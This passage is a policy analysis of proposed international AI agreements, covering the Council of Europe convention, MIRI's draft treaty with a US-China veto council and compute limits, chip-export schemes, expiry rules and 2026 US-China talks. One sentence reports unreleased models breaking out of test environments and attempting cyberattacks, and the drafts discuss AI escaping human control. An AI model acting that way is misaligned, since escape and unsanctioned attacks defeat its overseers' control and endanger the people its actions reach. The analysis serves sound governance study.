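ECNL (2023), a European civil society organisation that works on the law affecting non-profit groups, pointed out that human rights treaties already let governments restrict some rights for national security. The restrictions must have a clear basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. Under that approach, a government that uses AI for surveillance has to justify each restriction. A general exemption lets it skip the convention's duties altogether, including risk assessments and record-keeping. The July 2023 draft was closer to ECNL's approach and would still have let governments protect genuine secrets.

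The final exemption does not suspend existing human rights law, as its supporters can point out. This argument is strongest in Europe, where people can take their governments to an international court.

The compromise over companies probably influenced the United States' decision to sign. All five governments that had threatened to stay away have now signed. But the United States may have been bluffing, since the Biden administration had its own reasons to want a treaty that excluded China. Compliance is impossible to judge because the convention does not yet bind anyone.

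The record so far therefore supports the critics, since negotiators permanently weakened the text in return for signatures that a later government could ignore. But the critics' case is limited by uncertainty over whether a broader treaty was available. Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan might have stayed out along with the United States, leaving a treaty mostly among countries that the AI Act already covers. The exemptions also do not explain all of the delay in ratification. Norway promised on the day it signed to apply the convention's main duties to its companies, and it has not ratified either.

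## Draft AI treaties and who would hold power under them

The Council of Europe's convention does not limit how capable an AI model may be. Researchers have drafted agreements that would, and some drafts specify which governments would be in charge. No government has adopted one, so they provide no evidence on whether special rights work, but they illustrate how an agreement can set the same limits for every member and still leave nearly all the power with two of them.

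### The same limits for every member

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out fifteen treaty articles with a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development. Superintelligence here means AI much better than people at every intellectual task. The researchers think that building it with today's methods could kill everyone and that making it safe might take decades.

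The draft limits training compute, which it counts in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros).
- Nobody may put more than 10²³ FLOP into post-training, which is further training of an existing model.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

The draft treaty requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. It also restricts research that would make AI training much more efficient.

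These rules bind the United States and China as much as anyone else, so neither gets a special right like the one five states have to possess nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both would have to stop work they are already doing. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed limit.

The draft does not treat countries entirely equally, however, because it lets people keep using models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. This grandfather right mostly benefits the American and Chinese companies that own the best models. A company elsewhere could run a powerful open-weight model but could never train a rival to it. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting limits below current levels, but that treaty made its strongest members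 scrap ships, while the AI draft would not make anyone delete a model.

They allow this because many of the models are already public and nobody could stop people from using them. That reason is convincing for open-weight models but not for those companies keep on their own servers. They also judged that the models of August 2025 did not seem clearly able to speed up AI research much. That is no longer safe to assume, and the grandfather right is worth more the more useful the existing models are.

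### Control by two governments

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The council would set policy and the budget, oversee the technical body that handles daily work, and appoint that body's head. Both members would have to agree to any council decision, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could invite other states to join its discussions, but they would have no vote.

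The two vetoes reach into most of the agreement:

- **Inspections.** A challenge inspection, which checks a site where someone suspects cheating, needs the approval of both council members. The United States could therefore block one at an American site, and China at a Chinese one.
- **Violations.** The council decides whether a member has broken the rules, so either government could prevent a finding against itself.
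- **Equipment.** Nobody may transfer machines for making AI chips, even to another member, unless both agree.
- **Amendments.** A change to the agreement takes effect for every member as soon as the two council members accept it. Other members may suggest changes, but the council can ignore them.

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite rule. Any member can demand an inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Their amendment rule is also harsher than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, under which a change binds only the states that ratify it.

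The draft also allows any member to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, against a state it credibly believes is trying to build superintelligence. The right is formally equal, but in practice the United States or China could use it against most countries, and very few could use it against either of them. The council reviews each action afterwards, so the two could also shield their own strikes from criticism.

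The two governments would pay for these powers, since the draft makes council members fund the whole regular budget.

### A Brazilian request

Suppose Brazil has joined the agreement, and a group of Brazilian hospitals wants to use 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model that reads scans and patient records. That is half the amount at which the ban begins and fifty times the amount at which monitoring begins. The request would go through these steps:

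1. The hospitals would probably like to adapt an existing model, but their plan is five times over the limit for post-training. They have to train a new model from scratch or ask for an exception.
2. They need chips. By the MIRI researchers' estimate, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, so this run would take them about a year. A thousand H100s working equally efficiently would finish in six days, but only in a declared and monitored facility.
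3. Brazil reports the run to the technical body, with all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP. It also gives the body's staff supervised access to the training data, including the patient records. The body may refuse the run if it thinks the access is inadequate.
4. Inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
5. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must approve the run in writing. Either may refuse or demand changes.
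6. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause. It shares information about the run with the United States and China.

The draft gives the two inspectors no deadline and no list of acceptable reasons for refusing. Brazil could complain to the council, but the government that refused has a veto there. Brazil could instead ask for an exception, because the technical body may relax the limits for medical technology or presume that such runs are acceptable. Either council member can veto an exception too.

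American hospitals would also need China's signature, but if China refused unfairly, the United States could delay Chinese training runs until China changed its mind. Brazil could not delay anyone's runs. The vetoes therefore give the two leading states some protection from each other but leave the other members unprotected from both.

The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. The American and Chinese governments would decide whether hospitals could build their own medical models, while American and Chinese companies might want to sell models to those same hospitals. Non-nuclear states had a similar commercial worry about inspections in the 1960s, but those inspectors worked for an international agency.

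### The case for two vetoes

Scher and colleagues favor this design because they expect the United States and China to dominate any AI agreement, whatever its text, and want the formal powers to reflect that. They also argue that a small council can change the rules quickly to keep up with fast-moving technology, and that each government will insist on checking compliance itself because neither trusts the other.

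Negotiators could expand the list of two states to include others with military strength or influence over AI. The commentary takes no position on which ones.

Mistrust is a good reason for each government to have inspectors in the other's data centres. It even justifies some inspectors in Brazil, since a rival could have a friendly country train a model for it. But it does not require an unlimited power to refuse training runs. The inspectors could observe each run and raise objections, and a technical panel could rule on them within a fixed time.

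The argument that the two states need these powers to join is weaker than it looks. The MIRI researchers accept that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. A government that came to believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone would hardly need a veto to persuade it, because its alternative to joining would be terrible. A government that did not believe this would be unlikely to give up its most advanced AI work in return for a council seat. The veto could matter to a government that takes the danger seriously but fears that its rival's allies would outvote it.

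The training limits can also work with a different kind of council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a nearly identical text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives one seat each to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten more to elected members. Each member has one vote, none has a veto, and most decisions, including those on challenge inspections, need a simple majority. The other members could therefore send inspectors to an American or Chinese site against its government's wishes, although that government would still have to approve the inspectors.

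Brazil's hospitals would do better under this version. They would not need an American or Chinese signature, and they could begin the run if the treaty's agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked, but Brazil could appeal to the council. The agency would also keep information about the run confidential unless it found a violation.

It would be harder to persuade the United States and China to accept the wider council, because each would have one vote in fifteen on a body that could inspect its most sensitive facilities. The council would also be harder to reform, because every member must accept changes to the treaty's main text.

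### Chips in return for compliance

A government can also have power over others by controlling something they need. Belfield (2024) bases a proposal on this kind of power in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would set safety standards for the largest training runs and check whether each country's regulators enforced them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", the countries that make advanced AI chips would sell them in large numbers only to countries that passed these checks.

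The model for controlling AI chips is Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places restrictions on nuclear exports to states that lack safeguards. Belfield thinks chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each sensitive item on the nuclear exporters' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough to ignore the rules for long.

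The agreement would grow out of existing American export controls in four stages. Suppliers would first give every advanced chip a unique ID and record its owner in a registry. They would then track who was responsible for each chip, with random audits. Later chips could include features that confirm their location or stop them from working without continued permission. In the last stage, suppliers would refuse to sell to countries outside the system.

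Belfield's scheme would treat the Brazilian hospitals quite differently than the MIRI draft would. The scheme's extra scrutiny starts at around 10²⁶ FLOP, 200 times the size of the hospitals' run, so no foreign government would have to approve the run. But Brazil as a whole would first have to satisfy the agency. If it later failed to do so, it would lose access to new chips, and with the later features, suppliers might be able to switch off chips it had already bought.

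Belfield accepts that critics could accuse the agreement of dividing the world unfairly, as they have accused the nuclear treaty. Large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the conditions. He replies that the American chip controls already affect buyers worldwide and have strong support from both American parties. In 2024 he expected them to last for the foreseeable future. Under the agreement, a country would at least know what it had to do to get chips. He makes the same argument about China, which the controls cut off from the most advanced chips.

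That is a fair answer if the only choice is between conditional access and controls with no clear way out. It is less convincing as a defence of the whole arrangement, because the suppliers used what Gruber calls go-it-alone power to create the situation that makes their offer attractive.

The rule is the same for every country, but it would probably not bind them equally. In principle, the Netherlands or Taiwan could stop supplying the United States if it broke the standards. But Belfield doubts that allies could credibly make a similar threat, to withhold chips and talent from a purely American AI project, because the Asian suppliers depend on American military protection. He also expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, and suggests that a US-led partnership could carry out the largest training runs itself. Together, these proposals come close to a right to possess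 for one alliance.

One advantage of the suppliers' power over a veto written into a treaty is that it fades if other countries learn to make good chips. In 2024, Belfield thought that was years or even decades away. In 2025, Scher and colleagues noted that China already had a domestic industry producing some significant AI chips. The suppliers can slow other countries' progress by refusing to sell them chip-making machines, so their power might not end when it should.

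### How the limits would end

Permanent limits and temporary ones give different states an advantage. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how earlier agreements end, including the nuclear treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. None lists conditions that would end the whole treaty once its members met them. Their rules on ending mostly deal with states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

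Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and would need the members' approval. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The idea comes partly from the Vienna Convention of 1985, which began with research on the ozone layer and left firm limits for later. Under the AI agreement, the limits would apply from the start and only the conditions for relaxing them would come later.

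The MIRI draft has no end date. The researchers suggest that the limits could end once the field has a years-long record of solving safety problems and experts agree that the methods work, but the treaty text contains no such test. Both council members would have to consent to any permanent increase in the compute limit, so either could keep the limit in place for everyone, including a country that had fallen behind and wanted to catch up.

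A fixed term avoids that problem but gives the frontier states a different kind of leverage. When the nuclear treaty's first term ended in 1995, the non-nuclear states could bargain because their restraint was at stake. When an AI agreement's term ended, the United States and China would have the most valuable restraint to offer, since they could resume large training runs almost at once. Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to lapse would spend the last months getting ready. The other members might accept poor terms to keep the limits from lapsing.

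Finke adds that if unanimous agreement looks unlikely, the treaty could name a smaller group of members whose consent is enough to move to the next stage. If that group were the United States and China, they would gain a right to decide after five years, even if the original agreement gave them none.

The two proposals also have different rules for withdrawal. Finke would let a member leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

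The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice to withdraw. In that time, the departing state must give up or permanently disable its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making machines. After it leaves, other members may still attack its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. The council could probably enforce these terms against Brazil, but enforcing them against the United States or China would risk a war between nuclear powers. Withdrawal would therefore be much more realistic for those two than for any other member.

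The MIRI researchers mention a possible remedy that they leave out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip facilities that would let either government permanently shut down the other's chips. This would discourage withdrawal by the two states that are hardest to punish under a treaty.

### Named members or the most advanced members

A treaty that has to guarantee some states a place on its governing body can either name them or describe how states qualify. The United Nations has an example of each.

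The UN Charter names five permanent members of the Security Council: China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. A decision on anything but procedure needs nine of the council's fifteen votes, and any of the five can block it by voting against it. Amending the Charter requires two-thirds of all UN members to ratify the change, including all five. In the 1960s the members increased the number of elected seats from six to ten. The government in Beijing took over China's seat in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet one in 1991. But nobody has added or removed a permanent seat, although Germany and Japan, enemies of the five in 1945, now have larger economies than Britain or France.

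Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute, the outgoing board each year reserves seats for the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of raw materials such as uranium. It also reserves a seat for the most advanced member from each region not represented among the ten. The full membership elects the rest of the 35-member board. Each board member has one vote, and none has a veto.

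The list can change, sometimes for political reasons. South Africa held the reserved African seat until 1977, when the board gave it to Egypt, although South Africa's nuclear industry was more advanced. India has served on the board regularly despite never joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Scher and colleagues write that their council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". The board belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is more than ten years older than the treaty. More importantly, the council and the board have little in common beyond being small groups that oversee a technical staff of inspectors. The proposed council's membership and voting rules are much closer to those of the Security Council.

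| Body | Guaranteed seats | Veto | How the list can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Five named states | Yes, for each of the five | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five |
| Atomic energy agency's board | The most advanced members, overall and by region | None | The outgoing board decides every year |
| Council proposed by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Yes, for both | Both must agree |
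| Council in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft | The Security Council's five permanent members | None | Every party must accept |

The proposed AI council would be more exclusive than the UN Security Council. The United States and China could pass decisions and amend the treaty without any other country's support, whereas the Security Council's five permanent members need at least four other votes to pass a resolution and the support of most UN members to amend the Charter. A country that built an AI industry as strong as those of the United States and China would need the consent of both to get a seat, and each would have a reason to refuse if the newcomer was friendly with the other.

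An AI treaty could adapt the agency's formula by reserving seats for the members most advanced in developing models or producing chips. This would probably bring in the Netherlands and South Korea alongside the two frontier states. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join, because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice, under which Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear treaty but accepts the agency's inspections through an arrangement with the United States.

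Giving states power based on their AI capability could reward them for building what the agreement restrains, as with nuclear weapons. That would be a serious problem if qualifying states got a veto, but few governments would start an expensive AI programme to get one vote among 35.

The United States has belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 1957, even though the agency's board can outvote it. This is only modest evidence that the United States would join an AI body in which it had no veto, because the agency mostly inspects other countries and has no power over American warheads. An AI body that could stop American companies from training models would constrain the United States much more.

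### Where the comparison with warheads fails

The drafts borrow heavily from nuclear agreements, and critics have long argued that AI is too different for this to work. Hatz lists their main points: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is harder to detect, private companies develop it, experts disagree about its risks, and its progress is fast and hard to predict. She replies that a comparison can still be useful when it fails, because it can show why a nuclear rule would not suit AI.

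Belfield argues that inspectors could detect the largest training runs and monitor them much as they monitor uranium enrichment plants. A finished model is only software, but training the largest ones takes huge buildings, specialised chips and enormous amounts of electricity. If the trend he describes continued, a single run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Three other differences matter more for special rights.

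Nuclear tests made the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off easy to apply, but AI has no equivalent. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which would be too dangerous to test by experiment. The draft uses training compute as a substitute because no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Compute can be stated as a clear number, but there is no natural place to draw a line between states. Training one model with 10²⁵ FLOP is not a threshold comparable to China's first nuclear explosion in 1964. Any cut-off date would also be arbitrary, and would give companies a reason to rush through as many large training runs as possible beforehand.

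The second difference is that governments owned the warheads that the nuclear treaty let five states keep, while private companies own most of the leading AI models and the chips that run them. A special right for the United States would therefore in practice be a commercial advantage for a few American firms, which would have a strong interest in how the government used its veto. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet whatever conditions would relax the limits, whether or not this made AI safer.

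Private ownership also makes it harder for a government to keep its promises. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep their chips, under monitoring, but the United States might need to pay compensation if it forced them to move their equipment. Employees have some of the most important knowledge, and they can change jobs or countries. The MIRI researchers estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted research.

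The third difference is that the dangerous amount of compute keeps falling. The atomic energy agency has long used about 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount a state needs to make a bomb. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. That is less than half the level at which monitoring starts, so anyone could train such a model without telling the technical body.

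The draft restricts research as well as training, but even if those restrictions worked well, somebody would have to keep adjusting the limits as methods improved. The head of the technical body could change them in an emergency, but keeping a change beyond thirty days would require the council's approval, and either the United States or China could reject it. Control over future limits may be the most valuable privilege in an AI treaty, whereas in a treaty about warheads it is permission to keep them.

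## The United States and China: a deal between unequal powers

Proposals to put the United States and China jointly in charge of AI, such as the two-state council in the MIRI draft, assume that the two can first agree on limits for themselves. That may be the hardest part, because the United States is ahead and almost any limit on what they may build helps one at the other's expense.

Suppose China is eight months behind, meaning that its best models can do today what the best American ones could do eight months ago. The form of the limit then matters a great deal:

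- **A freeze** stops both countries where they are. China stays behind for as long as the freeze lasts.
- **An equal cap** at today's American level stops the United States while China carries on. At its present pace, China catches up in eight months. A cap at today's Chinese level would end the American lead at once, because the United States would have to withdraw its best models.
- **An equal slowdown** sounds neutral but helps the leader. If both countries progress at a quarter of their present speed, China needs 32 months to reach the level the United States has now.

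### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from three months to a year. The highest and lowest figures measure different things, and some have no stated method.

Before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, put the US lead at eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, but did not say how he measured it. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026), a column in Pakistan's Express Tribune, reports estimates of six to twelve months without naming their sources. Two other estimates compare the best closed models with the best models that anyone can download, which are Chinese. The research group Epoch AI compared them on cybersecurity in October 2026, and the researcher Sebastian Raschka compared their general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight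 Models?* (2026).

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Before the May 2026 summit | AI in general | 8 months behind |
| Epoch AI | 16 October 2026 | Cybersecurity skills of open-weight and closed models | 6 to 7 months behind |
| Mahmood | 2 November 2026 | Leading laboratories | 6 to 12 months behind |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Benchmark scores of publicly available models | About 3 months behind |
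| McGuire | Before the May 2026 summit | AI computing power produced in 2026 | About 2% of the American figure |
| Mahmood | 2 November 2026 | AI computing power produced | About 4% of the American figure |
| Epoch AI | 6 November 2026 | One of China's largest AI data centres and the world's largest | About 7% of its capacity |

Raschka's three-month figure probably understates the American lead, because American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. Chinese companies also train models on the outputs of American ones. This practice, called distillation, could raise their scores on standard tests more than their ability to make new advances.

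The gap in computing power is much wider. If China makes 2% to 4% as much as American firms, they make 25 to 50 times as much as China. But these figures leave out foreign chips, and Mahmood says most of China's computing power comes from American chips that its companies smuggle in or use remotely, so production understates the computing power Chinese developers have.

The two gaps give the two governments reason to prefer different kinds of limit. If shares of total computing power were based on existing data centres, the United States would keep an enormous advantage. An equal cap on each training run would remove much of that advantage in training, although the United States could still run many more copies of its models and more experiments. It might therefore lose its lead in the best single model but keep its lead in AI as a whole.

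### Widening the lead first

McGuire thinks China will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up. In his view, the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists misusing a model, and treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. His main evidence is a 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about American controls on chip exports.

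McGuire recommends limiting any new talks to safety and combining them with a "maximum pressure" campaign. The United States would stop Chinese companies from buying American AI chips, smuggling them through third countries or renting them through cloud services. Defence Matters lists his other proposals, including export licences for large chip orders worldwide and restrictions on Chinese access to advanced American models. He expects tighter export controls to extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks China would then value even modest limits on American AI, and would comply for fear of detection and reprisal.

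Extending the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24 would take a long time by the standards of AI. If Chinese progress stopped completely, the lead would reach 18 months after 10 months and 24 months after 16. If China kept going at half the American pace, reaching 24 months would take 32. McGuire also says that models are doubling in capability every four months. At that rate, American models would become 16 times as capable in the 16 months needed to reach the 24-month lead, and no agreement would cover them during that time.

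A larger American lead would worsen China's outside option, as McGuire intends, but it would also improve that of the United States. In the worked example with the 10 units of benefit, the leader quit once its outside option rose to 12. A government with a two-year lead may see little reason to limit itself, especially if its companies are earning most of the profits from AI. McGuire doesn't explain why it would negotiate, beyond the shared interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists.

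He is also more confident about future inspections than his view of present ones seems to allow. He says nobody could verify an agreement with China today, but expects superior American AI to make China fear detection later. This is possible, since AI might help to analyse satellite images or intercepted messages, but it is still a prediction. A treaty that relied on superior American AI for verification would also give the United States a special right in practice, because only the United States could check whether the other side was complying.

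Other American experts think the pressure would backfire. According to Domino Theory, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening chip controls in return for a safety pact. The consultant Paul Triolo says that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes makes technical talks harder. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to speed up China's efforts to make its own chips.

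There is some sign of this already. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said the Chinese were probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls may well hold China back for some time while also encouraging it to become self-sufficient.

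American policy on chip export controls is unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and calls something in between more likely.

### Threatening to slow China down

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib published *How to Make an AI Deal With China* in October 2026, shortly after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of the most advanced AI. By then, unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will refuse any deal on the pace of development that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore think the United States should seek a mutual deal and be ready to threaten "throttling" to get one.

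Throttling here seems to mean deliberately slowing China's progress from outside. The subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests a deal in which the United States refrains from throttling and China accepts a slower pace. McGuire would throttle first and negotiate once it had worked. Threatening to throttle could produce a deal sooner, without the gap having to grow first.

The threat would work only if China believed both that the United States would carry it out and that the United States would stop if China agreed. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its chip restrictions again. If the restrictions keep getting tighter whatever China does, China has little to gain by agreeing to a slower pace.

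Broader trade pressure on China has a discouraging record. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that China controls about 70% of the world's supply of rare earths, minerals that chip and electronics makers need, and has restricted their export in response to American pressure. When American tariffs made Chinese goods more expensive, companies rerouted their supply chains through other countries. Some large American chip companies have also earned more in China than at home. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* adds that China has reduced its dependence on the American market since the first round of Trump's tariffs. Threatening to restrict advanced chips would probably work better than threatening to restrict trade in general, because China cannot yet replace those chips, but China could still respond by cutting off the United States' supply of rare earths.

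Goldstein and Salib had earlier argued, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), that a rational United States would respond to DeepSeek's progress by collaborating. The Chinese company had matched recent American reasoning models in January 2025. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

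Even if that is true, the two countries could fail to agree on the form of restraint. Suppose each gets 1 unit of benefit from an unrestricted race. A freeze gives the United States 6 and China 2, and an equal cap gives the United States 2 and China 6. Both countries prefer either deal to the race, but each has a reason to hold out for its favourite, and the race continues while they argue. Accurate estimates of the danger would help them see that they should agree on something, but not which deal to choose.

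Some proposals ask for less, so that the two countries need not settle who may be ahead. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping the talks as an exchange of technical practices on subjects such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and excluding export controls. A Townhall (2026) column proposes one joint sentence acknowledging shared risk and an official on each side to build on it. Neither plan would stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

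### Why Beijing distrusts unequal terms

Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, says China is wary of agreements with a stronger side, partly because of the "unequal treaties". After Britain won the first Opium War in 1842, China had to hand over Hong Kong and open several ports to British trade. Other powers then obtained similar privileges. China lost control of its own tariffs, and many foreigners in the country answered to their own consuls instead of Chinese courts.

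According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and say that concessions to the United States during the Cold War contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a Townhall column, reports a similar view from Beijing, where a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union", after the columnist mentioned American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear risks.

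This makes a freeze that keeps China second look like a familiar trap. But China did accept heavier duties than other members when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Some of those duties were temporary, but others, such as the limits on export taxes, had no end date. China might therefore accept some disadvantage in an AI agreement if staying out looked worse, though it would be giving up much more than some protection for its exporters.

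Official Chinese statements avoid ranking the two countries. On 19 May 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" that needed to improve AI governance together, according to the government's website, gov.cn. Bessent did rank them, speaking of greater openness between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world".

At Shenzhen in November, Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He described the wider relationship as one based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. These remarks don't commit China to a particular limit, but the emphasis on reciprocity would be hard to reconcile with a permanent American lead written into a treaty.

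McGuire's claim that China cares little about AI safety may be too strong. The Chinese AI policy newsletter aisafetychina reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, spoke in Munich in February and urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Just before the May summit, the Communist Party's official newspaper described AI safety as a shared challenge. Mahmood adds that China's top intelligence official has warned that AI could threaten the party's rule. Even if China takes these dangers seriously, it could still refuse terms that keep it behind the United States.

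### Have only equals limited their weapons?

Mahmood makes a historical claim that supports both McGuire and the Chinese sceptics. He writes that every bilateral agreement on strategic arms came about either because the two sides were at overall parity or because one side decided it was better to accept a disadvantage than to keep losing. He finds no case of unequal states regulating a critical technology in which the leader gave up its overall advantage or the weaker state accepted limits on its development.

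His examples include the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the SALT II and START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, and New START, all of which set equal limits. But SALT II never took effect, and several agreements he leaves out fit that pattern less well.

| Agreement | Balance when the two sides signed | Terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The United States had several times as many warheads | Both stopped testing except underground | Still in force |
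| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Roughly equal overall, with different strengths | The Soviet Union could keep more missile launchers | Expired in 1977 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | The Soviet Union had many more of the missiles concerned | Neither could keep any | The United States left in 2019 |
| START II, 1993 | Russia was much weaker economically | Equal warhead ceilings, and a ban on the multi-warhead land missiles on which Russia relied | Never took effect |
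| New START, 2010 | The United States had more deployed launchers | Equal ceilings | Expired in February 2026 |

SALT I shows that parity need not mean equal numbers. It let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054. The Americans had more warheads and bombers, which the agreement did not limit. Congress still objected to the lower American limit and asked for equality in later treaties.

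The 1987 treaty required larger cuts from the Soviet Union, which led in the kind of missile it covered. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. New START also required larger cuts from the side with more launchers. When it took effect in 2011, the United States had 882 deployed launchers and had to cut to the limit of 700, while Russia had 521 and could have added some. But each country had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, so these cases weaken the claim only for particular weapons and do little to challenge the idea of overall parity.

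The clearest exception is the 1963 test ban. The Soviet Union was far behind in warheads but still accepted a restriction on developing them. The agreement was possible partly because it left underground tests legal, so both sides could keep improving their arsenals. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, denounced the ban as a fraud meant to preserve the existing nuclear powers' monopoly.

START II fits the second half of the claim, as does Japan's acceptance of a smaller fleet in 1922. Russia signed START II from a weak position, took seven years to ratify it and abandoned it in 2002, after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Disputes over missile defence and NATO's expansion also contributed. But if a weaker side signs because it expects to lose, it has a reason to leave once it expects to do better. McGuire's plan would face the same risk if China learned to make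 advanced chips.

The claim is also hard to disprove. It allows for agreements between equals and for agreements that a weaker state accepts reluctantly, so only a leader that voluntarily gave up its advantage would contradict it. Nearly all the evidence comes from a single rivalry. It seems fair to conclude that equal limits are much easier to negotiate when states are near parity, and that unequal states can still agree on rules that barely affect the balance between them.

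Trump's effort to replace New START with a treaty that includes China is a current test of a deal between unequal powers, and it is going badly. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has little reason to accept limits, with just over 600 warheads against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. A freeze would leave China with about an eighth as many warheads as either country. An equal cap of 1,000 would let China add nearly 400 but require the United States and Russia to give up more than 4,000 each.

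China may prefer to wait while its arsenal grows. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and Trump says it could match the American arsenal within ten years, according to Outlook India's *Trump Warns Beijing Will Catch US ‘Within 10 Years’ In Nuclear Weapons* (2026). After meeting Xi and President Putin on 19 November, Trump said a mutual limit would be hard to achieve, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026). The three leaders declared that nuclear conflict must never happen, but their declaration sets no limits on warheads.

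### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In May they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Bessent prepared the September summit with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, and American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

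The two governments emphasize different things in their accounts of the results. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes both sides' official texts from September.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange by November, and a channel for SI incidents | The two "can continue their dialogue on AI", prevent its misuse together and keep it under human control |
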